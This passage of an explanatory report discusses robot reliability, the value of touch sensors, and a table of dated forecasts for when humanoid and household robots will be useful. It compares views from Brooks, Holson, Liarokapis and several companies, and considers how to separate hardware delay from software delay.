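| Chance of packing five orders in a row without a mistake | 61% | 95% |
| Failed orders out of 200 a day | 19 | 2 |

The robot without a touch sensor fails on 19 orders a day, and its owner has to deal with them. A demonstration of five orders usually includes none of these failures, so a viewer might reasonably conclude that the robot doesn't need touch.

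Laboratory studies have not tested whether touch has this effect on robots that are already reliable. In 1,000 attempts at a step, a robot with a 1% failure rate would fail about ten times, and one with a 0.1% failure rate would fail about once. Toyota's team spread that many rollouts across all its tasks and sensor settings, and most of its policies failed at least a quarter of the time. A sensor that helps a poor policy might do little for a good one, or it might catch the rare errors that remain.

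The sensor must also be reliable. If false readings or worn pads spoiled nine orders in 100, they would cancel the whole gain in the table.

In April 2026, Generalist said its GEN-1 robotics model had reached 99% reliability and "production-level success rates", according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). If that rate applies to a single task, a run of ten such tasks would still fail about one time in ten.

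In Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*, Ajay Kulkarni, who runs a data company, argues that concerns about reliability also keep surgical robots under human control. Researchers trained a da Vinci robot on about 20 hours of video, and it stitched tissue by itself. Yet surgeons still direct every movement of the da Vinci robots in clinical use, because a failure could injure a patient. The same hardware is good enough for surgery when a person controls it, so the delay comes from a lack of assurance that software can control it safely.

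### Dated forecasts

Forecasters disagree by a decade or more about when robots will be useful in ordinary homes and workplaces. They also expect different obstacles.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main obstacle | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks (2025) | More than ten years until the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | Touch data and unfinished research | Open |
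| Brooks (2018) | Dexterous robot hands generally available between 2030 and 2040 | Decades of slow progress in hands | Open |
| Liarokapis (2025) | More than ten years until humanoids do dexterous work in homes | Dexterity | Open |
| Holson (2026) | At least six years until home robots, down from at least 15 | Reliability and safety | Already revised once |
| A humanoid company's CEO | Humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030 | None given | Open |
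| Agibot (2026) | The move to large-scale commercial use begins in 2026 | None given | Depends on the definition |
| BMW (2026) | Two humanoids in full production work in Leipzig by the end of 2026 | None given | Due this month |

In Brooks's view, researchers would first have to work out how to record touch and how a robot should use it to adjust a plan. Laboratory demonstrations would take more years, and products that customers want would take more again. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration. Software then often takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes even longer. On this view, a perfect touch sensor released tomorrow would only shorten the delay.

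Brooks is also sceptical about humanoids because of their legs. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, and by his estimate it needs about eight times as much energy to keep its balance. If it falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure someone, so he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. This hardware limit applies only to machines that walk on two legs. Holson told Scientific American that he prefers arms on a wheeled base partly for this reason. A wheeled robot that did every household chore would be a huge advance in embodied intelligence, but it would not disprove Brooks's forecast about walking humanoids.

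Brooks has kept score of his forecasts since 2018, and judges that they held up well but were slightly too optimistic. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house until at least 2025. By January 2026 he still knew of no such demonstration, and he no longer expects a working product this decade. "Not before" forecasts are fairly safe, however, because they fail only if something arrives early. He has promised to review his humanoid forecast every year until January 2037. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

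At a humanoid competition in Greece, the roboticist and company founder Minas Liarokapis forecast that humanoids would work in space before they work in homes, according to AP News' *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia* (2025). In the same report, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg blames the delay on a shortage of data. He estimates that robots are about 100,000 years behind language models in the amount of training data they have, and he recommends using conventional engineering to get robots into useful jobs where they can collect more. Luis Sentis, co-founder of the humanoid maker Apptronik, is more hopeful and sees such problems being solved day by day.

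The shortest forecasts come mostly from companies with robots to sell. The CEO's forecast of humanoids in 10% of US households would mean about 13 million of them, compared with the five million robots that factories have acquired over some sixty years. Brooks cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches, which grew 38% a year for eight years, as an example of very fast growth for a complex technology. If American homes had 10,000 humanoids today (an invented figure), reaching 13 million at that rate would take about 22 years. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would require the number to grow sixfold every year.

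Agibot's forecast is harder to check, because a company can count robots as deployed as soon as it builds or ships them. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that Agibot executives called 2026 the first year of deployment for embodied AI. *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, from Brooks's company, argues that a hundred robots at work are worth more than thousands merely produced. The clearest test is BMW's target for Leipzig, reported by Miami Herald, but even if BMW meets it, two robots would be little evidence of whether thousands could work profitably. Hexagon plans to put 1,000 of its Aeon humanoids into one factory (Koetsier, 2026, *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*).

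Kaan Dogrusoz, the chief executive of the robot maker Weave, said in late 2025 that humanoids were the right idea but that the technology wasn't ready, and compared them to Apple's Newton, a failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. He has a commercial reason to say the opposite, which makes his comment more credible.

### Separating hardware delay from software delay

No published survey or forecasting study appears to separate the delay caused by hardware from the delay caused by software. Rivière and Denain come closest, but they rate how well robots do each task today and don't estimate how much sooner robots would improve with better hardware. Researchers could ask experts when robots will be able to clean an unfamiliar kitchen, then ask again assuming that hands, sensors and onboard computers stay as they are in 2026. The experts would be counting on better hardware if their second date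 were much later, and treating software as the main source of delay if it were almost the same.

Holson's revised forecast is a small piece of this evidence. He used to think that even a demonstration of useful household work was a long way off. After robots with simple grippers and no force sensors did most of his tasks, he cut his minimum forecast from 15 years to six. His earlier forecast apparently included about nine years of delay that wasn't necessary for these demonstrations.

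The remaining six years are for making a product reliable and safe, and that work could easily take longer. Holson himself points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. If household robots took as long after the demonstrations of December 2025, people couldn't buy one until about 2040.
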